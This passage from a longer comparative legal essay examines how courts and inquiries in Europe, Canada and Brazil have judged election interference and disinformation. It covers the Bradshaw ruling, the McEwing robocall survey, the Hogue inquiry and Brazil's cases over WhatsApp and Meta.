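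The European Court of Human Rights also considered how hard it is to measure an influence campaign's effect on individual voters or on a result. It cited an earlier case of its own, about Latvian parties that had exceeded their spending limits. In that case, it said that many other factors affect voters' choices, and that establishing the exact causal link between excessive advertising and votes would be very difficult, if not impossible. Howard had tried to estimate such a link in *Wilson*. In *Bradshaw*, the Court concluded that this uncertainty should not stop governments from defending elections. It left them a wide choice of methods, partly because there was no international agreement on what works and partly because measures against disinformation can become censorship.

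Applying these principles, the court accepted that Russian interference had been intense enough that it could impair the right to free elections. It acknowledged shortcomings in Britain's first response, but found that two parliamentary committees had investigated thoroughly and independently. Parliament had since passed three Acts that, among other things, created an offence of foreign interference and required online campaign material to name its promoter. In July 2025 the seven judges unanimously found no violation.

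The court's reliance on the two committees is the least convincing part of the judgment. Both wrote their reports before the general election of December 2019, so neither could have investigated interference in the one vote that Article 3 did cover. The reports mainly discussed the Brexit referendum, which the article does not cover. The government mentioned a criminal investigation, but the court received no details of its progress or outcome. On the other hand, the applicants did not tell the court which further steps they wanted investigators to take. And if an investigation only has to inform future protection against interference, reports on earlier interference may be enough.

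Judge András Jakab agreed with the result but, in a concurring opinion, asked the court to specify which countermeasures the Convention forbids, permits and requires. He also wanted states to consider options such as guaranteeing researchers access to platform data. He compared election interference with secret surveillance, where people may be unable to prove that a covert operation affected them. In his view, the more evidence of harm the court demands from applicants, the stronger the case for requiring the state to investigate, because private individuals lack the technical means to collect that evidence.

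Pentney (2026), in *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections before the ECtHR*, takes this criticism further, arguing that the standard of evidence may be impossible for future applicants to meet, while states can meet their own obligations fairly easily. Applicants must provide "reasonable and convincing evidence" that interference is likely to impair the essence of the right, and suspicion is not enough. Bradshaw and the other applicants used parliamentary reports and the government's own admissions to persuade the court that the interference was serious. In a country where officials had published nothing, voters would have much less evidence.

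Pentney also criticises the uncertainty about what states must do. De Naeyer (2026), in *The Bradshaw Show*, similarly concludes that states must do something but that the court has left largely undefined what that is. She sees a possible opening for future cases because the judges examined a complaint about the electorate's collective interests without deciding whether the three politicians were themselves victims.

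The applicants asked the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, which can rehear important cases, to consider their case. Their solicitors, Leigh Day, said that they wanted a clear and enforceable duty to investigate credible foreign interference. The court refused the request and lists 8 December 2025 as the date the judgment became final.

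## Canada: fraudulent calls and foreign interference

Canadian voters who challenged six results from the May 2011 federal election relied on a survey, whereas the claimants in *Wilson* estimated changed votes from advertising figures. The survey asked people whether a fraudulent phone call had stopped them from voting. The judge applied a rule that the Supreme Court of Canada had used in October 2012 in a dispute over clerical errors.

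### *Opitz* and the magic number

The candidate with the most votes in each riding wins its seat in Canada's House of Commons. A court may annul a riding's result because of "irregularities, fraud or corrupt or illegal practices that affected the result". In Etobicoke Centre, Ted Opitz beat Borys Wrzesnewskyj by 26 votes. Nobody alleged fraud, but an Ontario judge threw out 79 votes because of irregularities and annulled the election because that number exceeded Opitz's margin.

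In *Opitz v. Wrzesnewskyj* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada reversed that decision by four votes to three. The majority kept the magic number test, under which a court should annul an election if the invalid votes equal or outnumber the winner's lead, but counted far fewer votes as invalid. The majority held that a challenger must show both that officials broke a rule meant to establish who may vote and that the person who voted had no right to. Any citizen who is 18 or older and lives in the riding has that right, and evidence of it can emerge after the election.

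On this basis the majority restored at least 59 votes:

- At two polling stations, 41 registration certificates were missing, but there was evidence that people had completed them and that someone had mislaid them later.
- At another station, officials had identified eight voters only by their relationship to the person who vouched for them.
- At a fourth, an official had signed ten certificates but the voters had not.

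That left 20 doubtful votes, fewer than the 26 needed.

Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin and two colleagues dissented and would have annulled the election. They regarded registration and identification as part of the right to vote and as essential safeguards, so a person who had not met those conditions on election day could not do so later. The court had not decided a disputed election since 1942. Pal (2012), in *Canadian Election Administration Goes to Court*, took the 4–3 split as a sign that the law was far from settled.

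The majority acknowledged that the test favours the challenger. Even if all 79 votes had been invalid and split between the two men, Opitz would have lost his lead only if at least 53 of them had been for him. The judges did not rule out a more realistic test, but nobody had offered them a statistical one that was reliable and kept the ballot secret.

### The calls about polling places

*McEwing v. Canada* concerned six ridings that Conservative candidates had won. Eight voters said that they or their spouses had received calls about polling places, usually after telling a Conservative caller that they would not support the party. All but one received a second call just before or on election day, in which a person or recording claimed to represent Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections, and said that their polling station had moved. The polling stations had not moved, and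 Elections Canada had made no such calls.

The organisers used telephones instead of social media accounts, but the voters faced most of the problems that Bell would. Unknown people posed as someone else, apparently chose their targets from political data, and left no list of the votes they affected. In one respect this was easier to prove than a case about persuasion, because people usually know whether they voted and can say whether a call stopped them.

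The best evidence came from Guelph, an Ontario city outside the six ridings. According to the Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2013), someone there used a false name, a prepaid phone and prepaid cards to send a recorded message to 6,737 numbers. The message directed people to a shopping mall, and an estimated 150 to 200 went. Some tore up their voter cards when they learned they could not vote there. An investigator linked the sender's internet address to one used by the local Conservative campaign, and a party official thought the phone list matched non-supporters in the party's database.

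Justice Richard Mosley set out three steps for annulling a result:

1. The challengers prove fraud or another listed violation on the balance of probabilities.
2. They show that at least one person in the riding did not vote because of it.
3. The judge decides whether to annul, using the magic number test or another suitable one.

The judge found that fraud had occurred. Callers had misled voters across the country, including in the six ridings, to suppress the votes of people who had said whom they supported. The most likely source of the callers' information was the Conservative database, but he made no finding that the party or its candidates were directly involved. He did not require the challengers to identify the callers because he thought that would be an "impossibly high standard of proof".

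Mosley was also flexible about the filing deadline. The law allows 30 days from when a voter knew or should have known of the fraud. The challengers filed almost eleven months after the election, but he accepted that they could not have recognised the calls as part of a fraud until the national media reported on the investigation in February 2012. Under a strict deadline running from election day, the organisers would have benefited from hiding what they had done.

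### A survey of lost votes

The eight voters had all voted or ignored the calls. A woman in a seventh case said that a call had stopped her from voting, but she lived in a neighbouring riding, and the court dismissed her application. The eight therefore needed another way to show that the calls had kept people from voting.

They hired Frank Graves, president of the polling company EKOS. In April 2012, his company dialled random numbers and asked people to answer recorded questions on their keypads. It collected 2,872 responses from the six ridings and 1,500 from 106 ridings with few or no known complaints. It asked respondents whether someone had told them that their polling station had moved, whether the caller claimed to be from Elections Canada and whether the call had caused them not to vote.

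In the six ridings, 117 people (4.1 percent) remembered a call about a changed polling station, and 39 said they had not voted because of such a call. The court scaled up the group who said they had not voted to the number of votes cast in each riding. The table repeats that calculation using the numbers of people instead of the judgment's percentages, some of which are inconsistent.

| Riding | Said a call stopped them | Estimated lost votes | Winning margin |
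|---|---|---|---|
| Winnipeg South Centre | 6 of 606 | 397 | 722 |
| Saskatoon–Rosetown–Biggar | 6 of 303 | 598 | 538 |
| Elmwood–Transcona | 8 of 487 | 543 | 300 |
| Nipissing–Timiskaming | 7 of 487 | 611 | 18 |
| Vancouver Island North | 4 of 523 | 453 | 1,827 |
| Yukon | 8 of 466 | 277 | 132 |

The Chief Electoral Officer had suggested a "reverse magic number" test, which is met if the number of people kept from voting exceeds the winner's lead. Four ridings would have met it. Like the original test, it favours the challenger. It counts every missing vote as a vote for the runner-up, though some of those people might have chosen the winner or another losing candidate.

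The estimates also depend on very few people. For eight people out of 487, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.7 to 3.2 percent. That is roughly 235 to 1,060 votes in Elmwood–Transcona, where the margin was 300. The lower end is also below the margin in Saskatoon and Yukon. The whole range is above the margin only in Nipissing–Timiskaming, where 18 votes separated the candidates. These intervals account for chance but not for false answers, which were the larger problem.

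### The attack on the survey

The Conservative members of Parliament hired Ruth Corbin, a market researcher, to criticise Graves's work. She pointed out that he had asked people about phone calls eleven months after the election, when they might have confused their own memories with news reports. Nobody had called back a sample of respondents to check their answers. The survey left out mobile phone users and could not exclude people under 18. It also offered entry in a $500 prize draw, so some people might have pressed buttons at random to reach the end.

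Some people who said a call had stopped them from voting also said they had voted. Corbin removed the answers she considered false or mistaken and adjusted for other faults, which reduced the estimated effect to zero. Mosley thought she argued too much like an advocate, but he never received a satisfactory explanation for the contradictory answers.

The comparison group was equally damaging, because fewer respondents in the six ridings than elsewhere said the fraudulent calls had kept them at home. If the calls had reduced turnout, the survey should have found the opposite. Graves suggested that voters in closely fought ridings are harder to discourage. That is possible, but the comparison still isn't evidence that the calls reduced turnout.

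Some respondents may have remembered different calls. A Conservative contractor had telephoned the party's own supporters and told them that Elections Canada had changed some voting locations at the last minute, though only one polling station had moved in the six ridings. Mosley called the contractor's message improper and said it might partly explain what people remembered.

The challengers also hired Neil Nevitte, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, to review both experts' work. He considered Corbin's criticism too harsh and saw no reason supporters of one party should have worse memories than supporters of another. He agreed with Graves about how widespread the calls were and whom they targeted, but said it was difficult to draw firm conclusions about their effect on turnout.

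### Why the results stood

Mosley admitted the survey as evidence but did not consider it reliable enough to cast doubt on any of the winners, even where the margin was small. Nobody in the six ridings had come forward to say that a call had kept them from voting, either on election day or after the story became national news. Without the survey, there was no evidence that the calls had changed any of the results.

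The Federal Court is inconsistent about how much doubt it requires to annul an election. In one passage, it says that judges should annul only if there is serious reason to believe that the results "would have been different". In another, it looks for a clear finding that they "could have been different". The survey met neither standard, but the choice between them could decide a case with better evidence.

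The challengers also argued that fraud could justify annulling an election if it damaged the election's integrity, regardless of its effect on the count. Mosley accepted that this was possible but thought the calls outside Guelph were too sparse to justify annulment. He would have annulled a result if the winning candidate or the candidate's agents had been involved, even if fewer votes were lost than the winning margin. In Bell's case, evidence that Archer's campaign ran the 400 accounts could therefore be more useful than a better estimate of their effect.

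In 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada annulled a federal election result because of one uncounted vote. Tatiana Auguste, a Liberal, had won the Quebec riding of Terrebonne by one vote in 2025. A woman then reported that her mail-in ballot, marked for the Bloc Québécois candidate, had been returned to her because Elections Canada had put the wrong postal code on the envelope. The judges ruled six to three that this was a serious irregularity and that one lost vote was enough to put a one-vote victory in doubt. Auguste won the new election by more than 700 votes. The challengers in *McEwing* lacked this kind of evidence from an identifiable voter with a verifiable reason for being unable to vote.

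### False stories about Kenny Chiu

Marie-Josée Hogue's inquiry into the 2019 and 2021 elections published an initial report in May 2024 and a final report in January 2025. Hogue warned in the initial report that further evidence might change some of its findings. The clearest online case in that report concerns Kenny Chiu, a Conservative member of Parliament for Steveston–Richmond East, a riding near Vancouver with a large Chinese community.

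In April 2021, Chiu proposed a public register of people who lobby for foreign governments. According to Hogue's *Initial Report* (2024), an Ontario news outlet published an anonymous Chinese-language post on 6 September claiming that anyone with ties to China might have to register. Other outlets repeated the story, and it spread on WeChat, a social media app popular with Mandarin speakers, alongside claims that the Conservative leader, Erin O'Toole, would ban the app. Chiu tried to respond, but Chinese-language media did not carry his answer. He lost his seat to a Liberal on 20 September.

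Canadian intelligence linked two of the outlets closely to the Chinese government or its media. Officials who monitored the posts saw signs of coordination but had no evidence that China directed it, and thought it could have arisen without direction. Hogue found strong indications of Chinese involvement but no definitive link. She added that China may not have needed to give orders, because people who want to help it often know what to do. Her explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim of Chinese involvement harder to test, since investigators would not expect to find an instruction.

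She found a "reasonable possibility" that the stories "could have impacted the result" in Chiu's riding, but wrote, "I go no further than that." She explained that the secret ballot made it impossible to connect the stories with anyone's vote, and that even if some votes had changed, nobody could tell whether there were enough to change the result. Her finding therefore does not mean that Chiu would probably have won without the stories.

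In a statement after the report's release, she said that disinformation in one riding "may have led to the election of one candidate over another". CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station, said she appeared to go a step further than her report. Her spoken statement sounds stronger because it leaves out the report's explanation, but "may have" still describes a possibility.

Interference can also matter before the general election begins. In 2019, intelligence suggested that people close to Chinese officials had bused international students to the meeting where the Liberals chose their candidate for Don Valley North, a safe Liberal seat in the Toronto area. The contest was very close. Hogue could not determine how many students came or how they voted. If the students changed the result, they probably changed which Liberal entered Parliament but not which party held the seat.

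### Why the national result was easier to judge

Hogue could conclude that the Liberals would have governed anyway without knowing how many votes had changed, because the suspicious activity could have affected only a handful of ridings and the Liberals had a large lead in seats. In 2021 they won 160 seats to the Conservatives' 119. The Conservatives had asked officials to examine 13 ridings. Even if interference had switched all 13 from the Conservatives to the Liberals, the Liberals would have led by 147 to 132 without it.

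O'Toole told the inquiry that his party's projections in certain ridings had worsened as the false stories spread, but he accepted that too few ridings were affected to change which party governed. That conclusion is more credible because the losing side accepted it, although the seat totals support it on their own. Hogue also concluded that interference had probably affected some votes, but that its impact was likely slight.

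The Office of the Commissioner of Canada Elections, which enforces federal election law, also reviewed the concerns about the 2021 election. It did not find enough evidence to open an investigation or to prove the elements of an offence. It noted that election law may not regulate everything that the public regards as foreign interference. The inquiry could therefore find interference in the same events even if the Office had no case to pursue.

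### When officials warn the public

Since 2019, Canada has had a procedure for warning voters during a campaign, the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol. Five senior public servants decide whether to issue a warning: the head of the public service, the prime minister's national security adviser, and the top officials for justice, public safety and foreign affairs. A task force from the intelligence agencies, the federal police and the foreign ministry gives them information. The government chose public servants because ministers running for re-election would have an interest in what voters hear.

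The panel issues a warning if it concludes that one or more incidents, alone or together, threaten Canada's ability to hold a free and fair election. The possibility of such a threat is not enough. The threshold is high because a warning could itself reduce confidence in the election or appear to favour a party. If the threshold were low, a foreign government could also provoke warnings to create distrust or draw attention to its own false stories.

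The panel found some foreign interference in 2019 and 2021 but issued no warning in either campaign. By 9 September 2021, the foreign ministry had detected the stories about Chiu and O'Toole. The panel stayed silent partly because officials could not establish that a foreign state was responsible or distinguish the posts from ordinary political argument, which may include falsehoods. The panel also thought the false claims had been dealt with, since Chiu had answered them on his social media and the story about O'Toole had faded before election day.

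Hogue considered the decision reasonable at the time but doubted the last reason. A false story can influence people before it fades, and a candidate's reply may never reach those who saw it. She also asked whether the government should need to be certain who is responsible before it acts, since such certainty is rare online. Officials have less drastic options than a national warning. In 2019, for example, Facebook removed an article about Prime Minister Justin Trudeau after government officials contacted the company.

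CTV News' *Five areas Canada's foreign interference commissioner says needs more investigation* reports that she agreed with the high threshold for disclosing interference, because disclosure reduces public trust, but thought people were right to want officials to "shine a light" on interference.

### What a judge, an inquiry and a panel need to know

| Decision-maker | Question | Who was responsible? | How many votes changed? |
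|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in *McEwing* | Should the result in this riding stand? | Not needed to prove fraud, but a candidate's involvement could justify annulment | At least one lost vote, and normally enough to put the winner in doubt |
| Hogue inquiry | Did foreign states interfere, and with what effect? | Strong indications were enough for a cautious finding | No estimate needed to report a possibility |
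| Panel of officials | Is there a threat to a free and fair election now? | Central to the decision about Chiu, because Canadians may legally say the same things | Unknown, because the campaign is still under way |

The judge in *McEwing* could find fraud without identifying the culprit because sending voters to the wrong polling station to stop them from voting is fraud, whether the caller is a foreign agent or a party volunteer. But whether a misleading post about Chiu's bill is interference or legitimate political speech can depend on whether the Chinese government arranged it or a Canadian wrote it independently. Cases about persuasion will therefore often depend on attribution much more than *McEwing* did.

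Hogue found a reasonable possibility that the stories could have affected the result in Chiu's riding. That would probably not have met Mosley's test, which required serious reason to believe that the result would have been different. A challenger would also have had to show that the posts amounted to fraud or another listed violation. *McEwing* does not settle whether persuading someone to switch their vote counts the same as keeping them from voting, because the voters in question had all allegedly stayed home.

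The panel could not wait for either kind of evidence, because a warning is useful only before people vote. But a warning about Chiu would have become part of the campaign, and might have won him sympathy or spread the false claims to voters who had not yet heard them. Any later estimate of the original stories' effect would have had to separate it from the effect of the warning.

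## Brazil: punishment without proof of a changed result

Under Brazil's gravity test, a court can remove a winning candidate from office if the misconduct was serious enough, whether or not it could have changed the result. In presidential elections, the test is applied by the Superior Electoral Court (TSE), which also organises the voting. In October 2021, its judges ruled on two cases about online campaigning in 2018. They dismissed a complaint about mass WhatsApp messages that had helped the president, and removed a state deputy over a single broadcast.

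### What Article 22 punishes

Article 22 of Complementary Law 64 of 1990 lets a party, coalition, candidate or electoral prosecutor ask for an investigation into three kinds of abuse that benefit a candidate: abuse of economic power, abuse of official authority and misuse of the media. Courts used to ask whether the abuse had the potential to alter the result. In 2010 Congress added a clause requiring judges to disregard that potential and consider only "the gravity of the circumstances". Justice Luis Felipe Salomão, who wrote the leading vote in the WhatsApp case (TSE, *Ação de Investigação Judicial Eleitoral 0601968-80.2018.6.00.0000*), regards gravity as a broader concept than the potential to alter the result.

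Under the law, a candidate who benefited from the abuse loses their registration to stand or, if they have already won, their diploma, the certificate that entitles them to hold office. People who took part in the abuse become ineligible to stand for eight years after the election.

Under earlier rulings that Salomão cites, judges can take the diploma from a candidate who neither took part in the abuse nor agreed to it, because Article 22 protects the election itself. Ineligibility, however, is a personal sanction and depends on the candidate's own role. If a president, governor or mayor loses office in this way, Brazil normally holds a new election, so the consequence can be the same as under an outcome test.

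In Brazil, Bell would have to show that the 400 accounts amounted to one of the listed abuses, that they benefited Archer and that the abuse was grave. Bell would not need to prove that the accounts switched 5,001 votes or that Archer controlled them.

A 2019 TSE ruling divides gravity into a qualitative part, how reprehensible the conduct was, and a quantitative part, whether its repercussions were significant enough to influence the balance of the contest. Under that ruling, judges should still weigh the electoral effects, but these no longer decide whether there was abuse. Judges therefore do not have to ask whether the messages could have changed the winner, but they must still ask whether the messages mattered to the contest, and the two questions are hard to separate.

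### The evidence about WhatsApp in 2018

Jair Bolsonaro beat Fernando Haddad of the Workers' Party (PT) by about 10.8 million votes in the presidential runoff of 28 October 2018. Ten days before the runoff, the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* reported that businesspeople were paying for a WhatsApp campaign against the PT. Haddad's coalition filed a complaint before the vote.

The coalition filed a second complaint in December, after another *Folha* report. The coalition alleged that someone had obtained the personal data of 10,000 people born between 1932 and 1953, used the data to register SIM cards, and opened WhatsApp accounts with them. Under an outcome test that required an actual effect, the coalition would have had to connect these messages to nearly 5.4 million switched votes.

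WhatsApp supplied the strongest evidence. It told the court that in October 2018 it had learned of four marketing firms advertising bulk messages, which its terms of service forbid. It banned an account linked to a firm called Yacows on 11 October and two linked to SMSMarket on 25 October. Its spam filters had detected behaviour typical of automated mass messaging in the SMSMarket case.

A website linked to Yacows advertised three working shifts, from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., and a capacity of 40,000 to 75,000 messages a day. At the higher rate, one firm could have sent about 1.6 million messages in the three weeks between the two rounds. The advertised capacity is a sales claim and does not show how many messages the firm sent, how many were political or how many times people forwarded them.

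The rest of the evidence came mainly from two inquiries at Brazil's Supreme Court:

- Joice Hasselmann, a member of Congress who had supported Bolsonaro in 2018, described an organised group around him that spread false stories and attacks. She said that robots for sending messages cost about 15,000 to 20,000 reais.
- Alexandre Frota, another former ally in Congress, remembered a lunch with Bolsonaro during the campaign year. Bolsonaro's son Carlos said they needed to pay to boost posts on Facebook, Bolsonaro replied that they would have to find the money, and Carlos suggested someone to ask.
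- The federal police found that people had run pro-Bolsonaro accounts from computers in the Chamber of Deputies and Rio de Janeiro's city council in 2017 and 2018.
- The Atlantic Council, a research organisation that worked with Facebook, linked members of Bolsonaro's past and present staff to a network of fake accounts. One anonymous Instagram page in the network had 492,000 followers. Facebook found no evidence that directly connected Bolsonaro or his sons to the fake accounts.

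Salomão concluded that the evidence left no doubt that an organised network of supporters and people close to Bolsonaro had sent mass WhatsApp messages to benefit him.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. WhatsApp's records show that firms sent bulk messages during the campaign, but not who hired them. Most of the material from the Supreme Court concerns Facebook and Instagram, and Salomão inferred that the same people had worked in a similar way on WhatsApp. That inference is reasonable, but he acknowledged that nobody knew what the WhatsApp messages said, which makes it difficult to be certain that they helped a particular candidate.

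Salomão also had to decide whether a messaging app counts as "media" under a 1990 law. Courts had traditionally applied the law's ban on misusing the media to television, radio, newspapers and magazines, but he reasoned that the law's wording sets no limits on the format. He therefore proposed a general rule that mass messages spreading disinformation against a candidate's opponents can be an abuse of economic power, a misuse of the media or both, if the conduct is grave enough.

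### Why the claim failed

Salomão proposed five criteria for judging gravity in such cases. The coalition had not proved enough on any of them.

| Criterion | What Salomão found |
|---|---|
| Content: did the messages contain negative propaganda or false information? | Unknown, because the coalition had not submitted copies of the messages |
| Resonance: how did voters respond to the content? | Unknown |
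| Reach: how many messages went out? | Unknown |
| Participation: how far were the candidates involved? | Signs that Bolsonaro knew, which were not enough without the other elements |
| Company funding: did companies finance the campaign for this purpose? | Not reliably proved |

The last criterion depends on the Supreme Court's 2015 ban on corporate donations. A firm that a candidate's campaign hires to send messages is a supplier, but an outside company that pays for the messages is an illegal donor. Salomão said that evidence of mass messaging does not by itself show that an outside company paid for it.

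Much of the missing evidence probably once existed. Salomão pointed out that the coalition could have collected screenshots from people who received the messages, and that it had filed one complaint during the campaign. Instead, it relied mainly on newspaper reports, which he considered serious journalism but not sufficient proof to convict anyone.

WhatsApp explained its records to the court in November 2019, too late for much to be recovered. The company kept access logs for only six months, so those for October 2018 would have expired by about the end of April 2019. The logs show when and from which internet address someone used an account, but not the text of the messages.

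The coalition asked for more evidence, including bank records and testimony from Bolsonaro's wife and two of his sons. Salomão refused. He thought the evidence would at best confirm that mass messaging had taken place, which he already accepted, and would not reveal what the messages said, how many people received them or how they reacted. He seems right about most of the witnesses, but it is less clear that he was right about the bank records. A payment to a messaging firm could have shown who paid, and an invoice might have listed the number of messages.

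Salomão also noted that more than 100 million people had voted, about 57 million of them for Bolsonaro and his running mate. He said that such a total did not give candidates immunity, but that courts should not impose sanctions in a way that was "disconnected from reality". The law requires judges to disregard whether abuse could have changed the result, yet the large vote total made him more reluctant to act. The same number of messages might have counted as grave in a mayoral race.

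On 28 October 2021, all seven judges voted to dismiss the complaints. The case had lasted about three years, almost three quarters of Bolsonaro's term. Under Brazilian law, one year is the maximum reasonable length for a case that could remove someone from elected office.

Three of Salomão's criteria resemble the evidence needed under an outcome test. Content, reach and resonance correspond roughly to what voters saw, how many of them saw it and whether it affected them. The gravity test would still have been easier to satisfy, because if the coalition had submitted a set of false messages and proof that millions of people had received them, it would not have had to estimate how many recipients changed their votes. But it needed evidence of exposure and had almost none.

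### Fachin's objections

Justice Edson Fachin, in *Voto de fundamentação divergente*, agreed that the claim failed and that mass messaging could in principle be an abuse. He objected to each of the five criteria and refused to adopt them for this case or later ones.

On content, Fachin pointed out that negative campaigning is legal and that candidates may attack each other fiercely, including on radio and television. Salomão had also asked whether the information was "effectively" untrue, and Fachin thought this word could give judges too much discretion.

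He called proof of resonance impossible because a court would have to know everything else that went into a person's vote to learn how a message affected it. Trying to find out could also come close to violating the secrecy of the ballot. He also criticised the assumption that improper content can only harm voters. He argued that a judge who assumes this imposes a personal moral standard on everyone else and ignores voters' ability to judge a story for themselves.

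This is his strongest objection. Since the 2010 amendment, challengers have not had to show that abuse could have changed the result. If courts then require proof of how voters responded, they bring back a similar question. Salomão might have meant something more modest, such as whether voters shared a message or newspapers repeated it. A court can measure that, but like views and reposts, it would show only that the material had spread.

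Fachin also objected that counting messages means treating every recipient as a reader. He found the "degree of participation" too vague, because it is unclear how much involvement justifies a sanction. He considered the funding criterion unnecessary, since money from companies is already illegal and grave in itself. Businesspeople may still donate as individuals, within the legal limits, if the campaign declares the money.

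He did not propose his own list to replace the five criteria. Lower courts therefore have criteria they know are contested, and a campaign that wants to stay within the law has to guess which ones a judge will stress.

The two judges also read the evidence differently. Salomão saw no room for doubt, but Fachin found no reliable indication that the firms' bulk messages had favoured Bolsonaro, and no adequate proof that the accused had known about them. Citing the 2021 ruling simply as proof that the messages helped Bolsonaro leaves out that at least one judge in the majority rejected that finding.

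They also disagreed about procedure. Fachin argued that a court should decide whether requested evidence is relevant, not predict what it would show. Otherwise, judges can refuse a party's evidence and then dismiss the case for lack of proof. He still voted to refuse the coalition's requests because it had not explained how the proposed witnesses were involved in the events in its complaints.

### Francischini: one broadcast, one known speaker

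On the same day, the TSE voted six to one to remove Fernando Francischini from the state assembly of Paraná and make him ineligible for office. While people were still voting in the first round in 2018, Francischini, then a federal deputy, had falsely told viewers of a live Facebook broadcast that electronic voting machines had been rigged against Bolsonaro. The court found that he had abused his authority as a deputy and misused the media.

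He would have kept his seat if removing him had required proof that the broadcast won it for him. It almost certainly did not, since he received more votes than any other candidate for the assembly and spoke shortly before the polls closed.

The evidence had none of the gaps that defeated the WhatsApp complaint. A recording showed what Francischini had said, and attribution was not in dispute because he had spoken under his own name. Facebook's public counters gave at least a rough measure of his audience, which was in the millions. The judges did not need to know how anyone had voted to assess the harm, because they treated a false attack on the voting system as damage to the election itself.

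The two rulings are consistent, but together they create an awkward incentive to hide an operation. A politician who lies openly leaves a complete record for the court, while a campaign that hires intermediaries to send false messages through a private app leaves much less, even if it reaches more people. The gravity test removes the need to prove a changed result, but it does not make hidden operations easier to document.

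Francischini's removal was also controversial because the TSE had not clearly announced before 2018 that it would apply the rule on media misuse to social media this way. Supreme Court Justice Kassio Nunes Marques suspended the decision in June 2022, but a panel of the court restored it days later by three votes to two.

### The 2026 election: a complaint against the platform

Jair Bolsonaro's son Flávio was the family's next presidential candidate. Before the first round, the PT asked the TSE to punish him because his party had shown an AI-generated video of his father at its convention. A majority of the judges declined to punish him, according to *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (Abrão, 2026).

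Flávio Bolsonaro won 47 percent of the vote in the first round on 4 October, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the PT won 45 percent. ABC News' *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (2026) reports that Lula's campaign sued Meta on 15 October, ten days before the runoff. The campaign said that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was using biased algorithms and AI restrictions to favour Bolsonaro. It also accused Meta of suppressing Lula's posts, according to AFP's *Brazil's Lula accuses Meta of election interference*.

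Unlike the earlier cases, this complaint did not depend on fake accounts or paid messages, and Lula's campaign knew whom it was accusing. The dispute was about whether Meta had treated the candidates differently and, if so, whether it meant to. A deliberate, hidden preference for one candidate would fit the definition of an influence operation, but a software fault would not, even if a candidate lost just as many views.

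ABC News' *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026) gives Meta's response. The right-hand column of the table lists evidence that could help settle each point.

| Incident | Meta's explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| View counts on Instagram Reels stopped updating | A fault froze the counts in more than 100 countries, but people still received the videos | Internal delivery records for both candidates' videos |
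| Advertisers could not turn existing Instagram posts into advertisements | A fault affected one advertising tool for one day | Failed attempts by each campaign |
| Meta AI, the company's assistant, would not create images of Lula | A loophole involving first names and candidates' ballot numbers; users could create images of Bolsonaro for another day | Logs of requests and changes to the filter |
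| Instagram and WhatsApp recommended Bolsonaro's channels | None in its statement | The number of recommendations, and who received them |

The first two explanations are plausible. A company that wanted to harm Lula would have little reason to freeze view counts in more than 100 countries. But a worldwide fault can still affect two campaigns unequally, for example if one relies more on short videos or had planned to launch its advertisements that day.

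The recommendations are a more serious problem for Meta because the TSE had ruled that practice illegal. They also put Bolsonaro's channels in front of users who had not asked for them, whereas a frozen counter hides information about an audience without necessarily shrinking it. However, we cannot tell from the recommendations alone how many voters saw them.

On 16 October, *Folha* reported on leaked messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been unable to boost certain posts. The messages are good evidence that the restriction was real, because the employees were describing their own systems. They also weaken the claim of bias. According to the newspaper, the engineers blamed system failures and automated errors, and they probably had less reason to hide bias from colleagues than from a court.

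Both sides could also have been partly right, because equal treatment can mean equal rules or equal reach. Meta insisted that it applies the same rules to every candidate. But if a system promotes whatever people share most, identical rules will give more reach to the candidate with the more active followers. To check that the rules are equal, a court would need to inspect the software and how Meta uses it. Requiring equal reach would be a much greater intervention in a campaign, because the court would have to decide how much attention each candidate deserves.

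### What the R$7.5 million fine punished

By 16 October the TSE had ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally. Three days later, Dominican Republic Post's *Brazilian court orders Meta to prove Lula and Bolsonaro get equal treatment* (2026) reported that the court had doubled the daily fine for failing to comply. Hundreds of people protested outside Meta's office in São Paulo the same day.

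On 20 October, Meta told the court that it had put the required measures in place. If its software blocked or limited a presidential campaign's advertising account, an employee would now review the decision within two hours. ABC News also quotes the company as saying that the court-ordered restrictions did not affect organic posts, which nobody pays to promote.

Lula won the runoff on 25 October by more than 4.4 million votes. The reversal since the first round does not show that the order helped him, because about 8 percent of the first-round vote had gone to other candidates, whose supporters had to choose again, and some people vote in only one round. His victory also does not show that Meta was neutral, since a candidate can win despite unfair treatment.

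The TSE fined the company on 10 November. Hughes (2026), in *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3 million for failing to comply with court orders*, gives the calculation:

- three days at 500,000 reais, from 17 to 19 October, or 1.5 million;
- six days at 1 million reais, from 20 to 25 October, or 6 million.

The court fined Meta a total of 7.5 million reais for delays, incomplete information and data that the court had difficulty verifying. *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições* (Maia, 2026) likewise reports that Meta missed deadlines and wasn't transparent in the information it supplied. The judges were unanimous. According to *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* (Macia, 2026), Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze, who led the case, proposed the fine but rejected a separate penalty for disrespecting the court.

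The fine was therefore not a finding that Meta had favoured Bolsonaro, although some coverage gave that impression. Jornal de Brasília's *Multa de R$ 7,5 mi aplicada à Meta por tratamento desigual* (2026) calls it a fine for unequal treatment in its headline, but says in its summary that Meta had disobeyed part of the court's orders. The money went to a public fund for political parties, not to the PT.

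The judges said there was no evidence so far that Meta had tried to influence the outcome. Bellizze added that such a conclusion "would require compelling evidence of intent", presented in full proceedings. A candidate might still lose office without proof of the company's intent, because under Article 22 judges can take the diploma from someone who benefited from another person's abuse.

The phrase "no evidence so far" also has limited value here, because the best evidence of unequal treatment would have been Meta's information, which the court had just found incomplete and hard to verify. Unlike the British government after the Brexit referendum, the TSE had at least asked for evidence.

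A fine for withholding information is useful because a court can impose it without ruling on votes, intent or even bias. But the daily amounts were small for a company of Meta's size, and the total was set 16 days after the runoff. If the missing records had shown a serious bias, voters would not have known when they voted. The European Union has tried to reduce this dependence on platforms' cooperation by requiring large ones to give approved researchers access to data.

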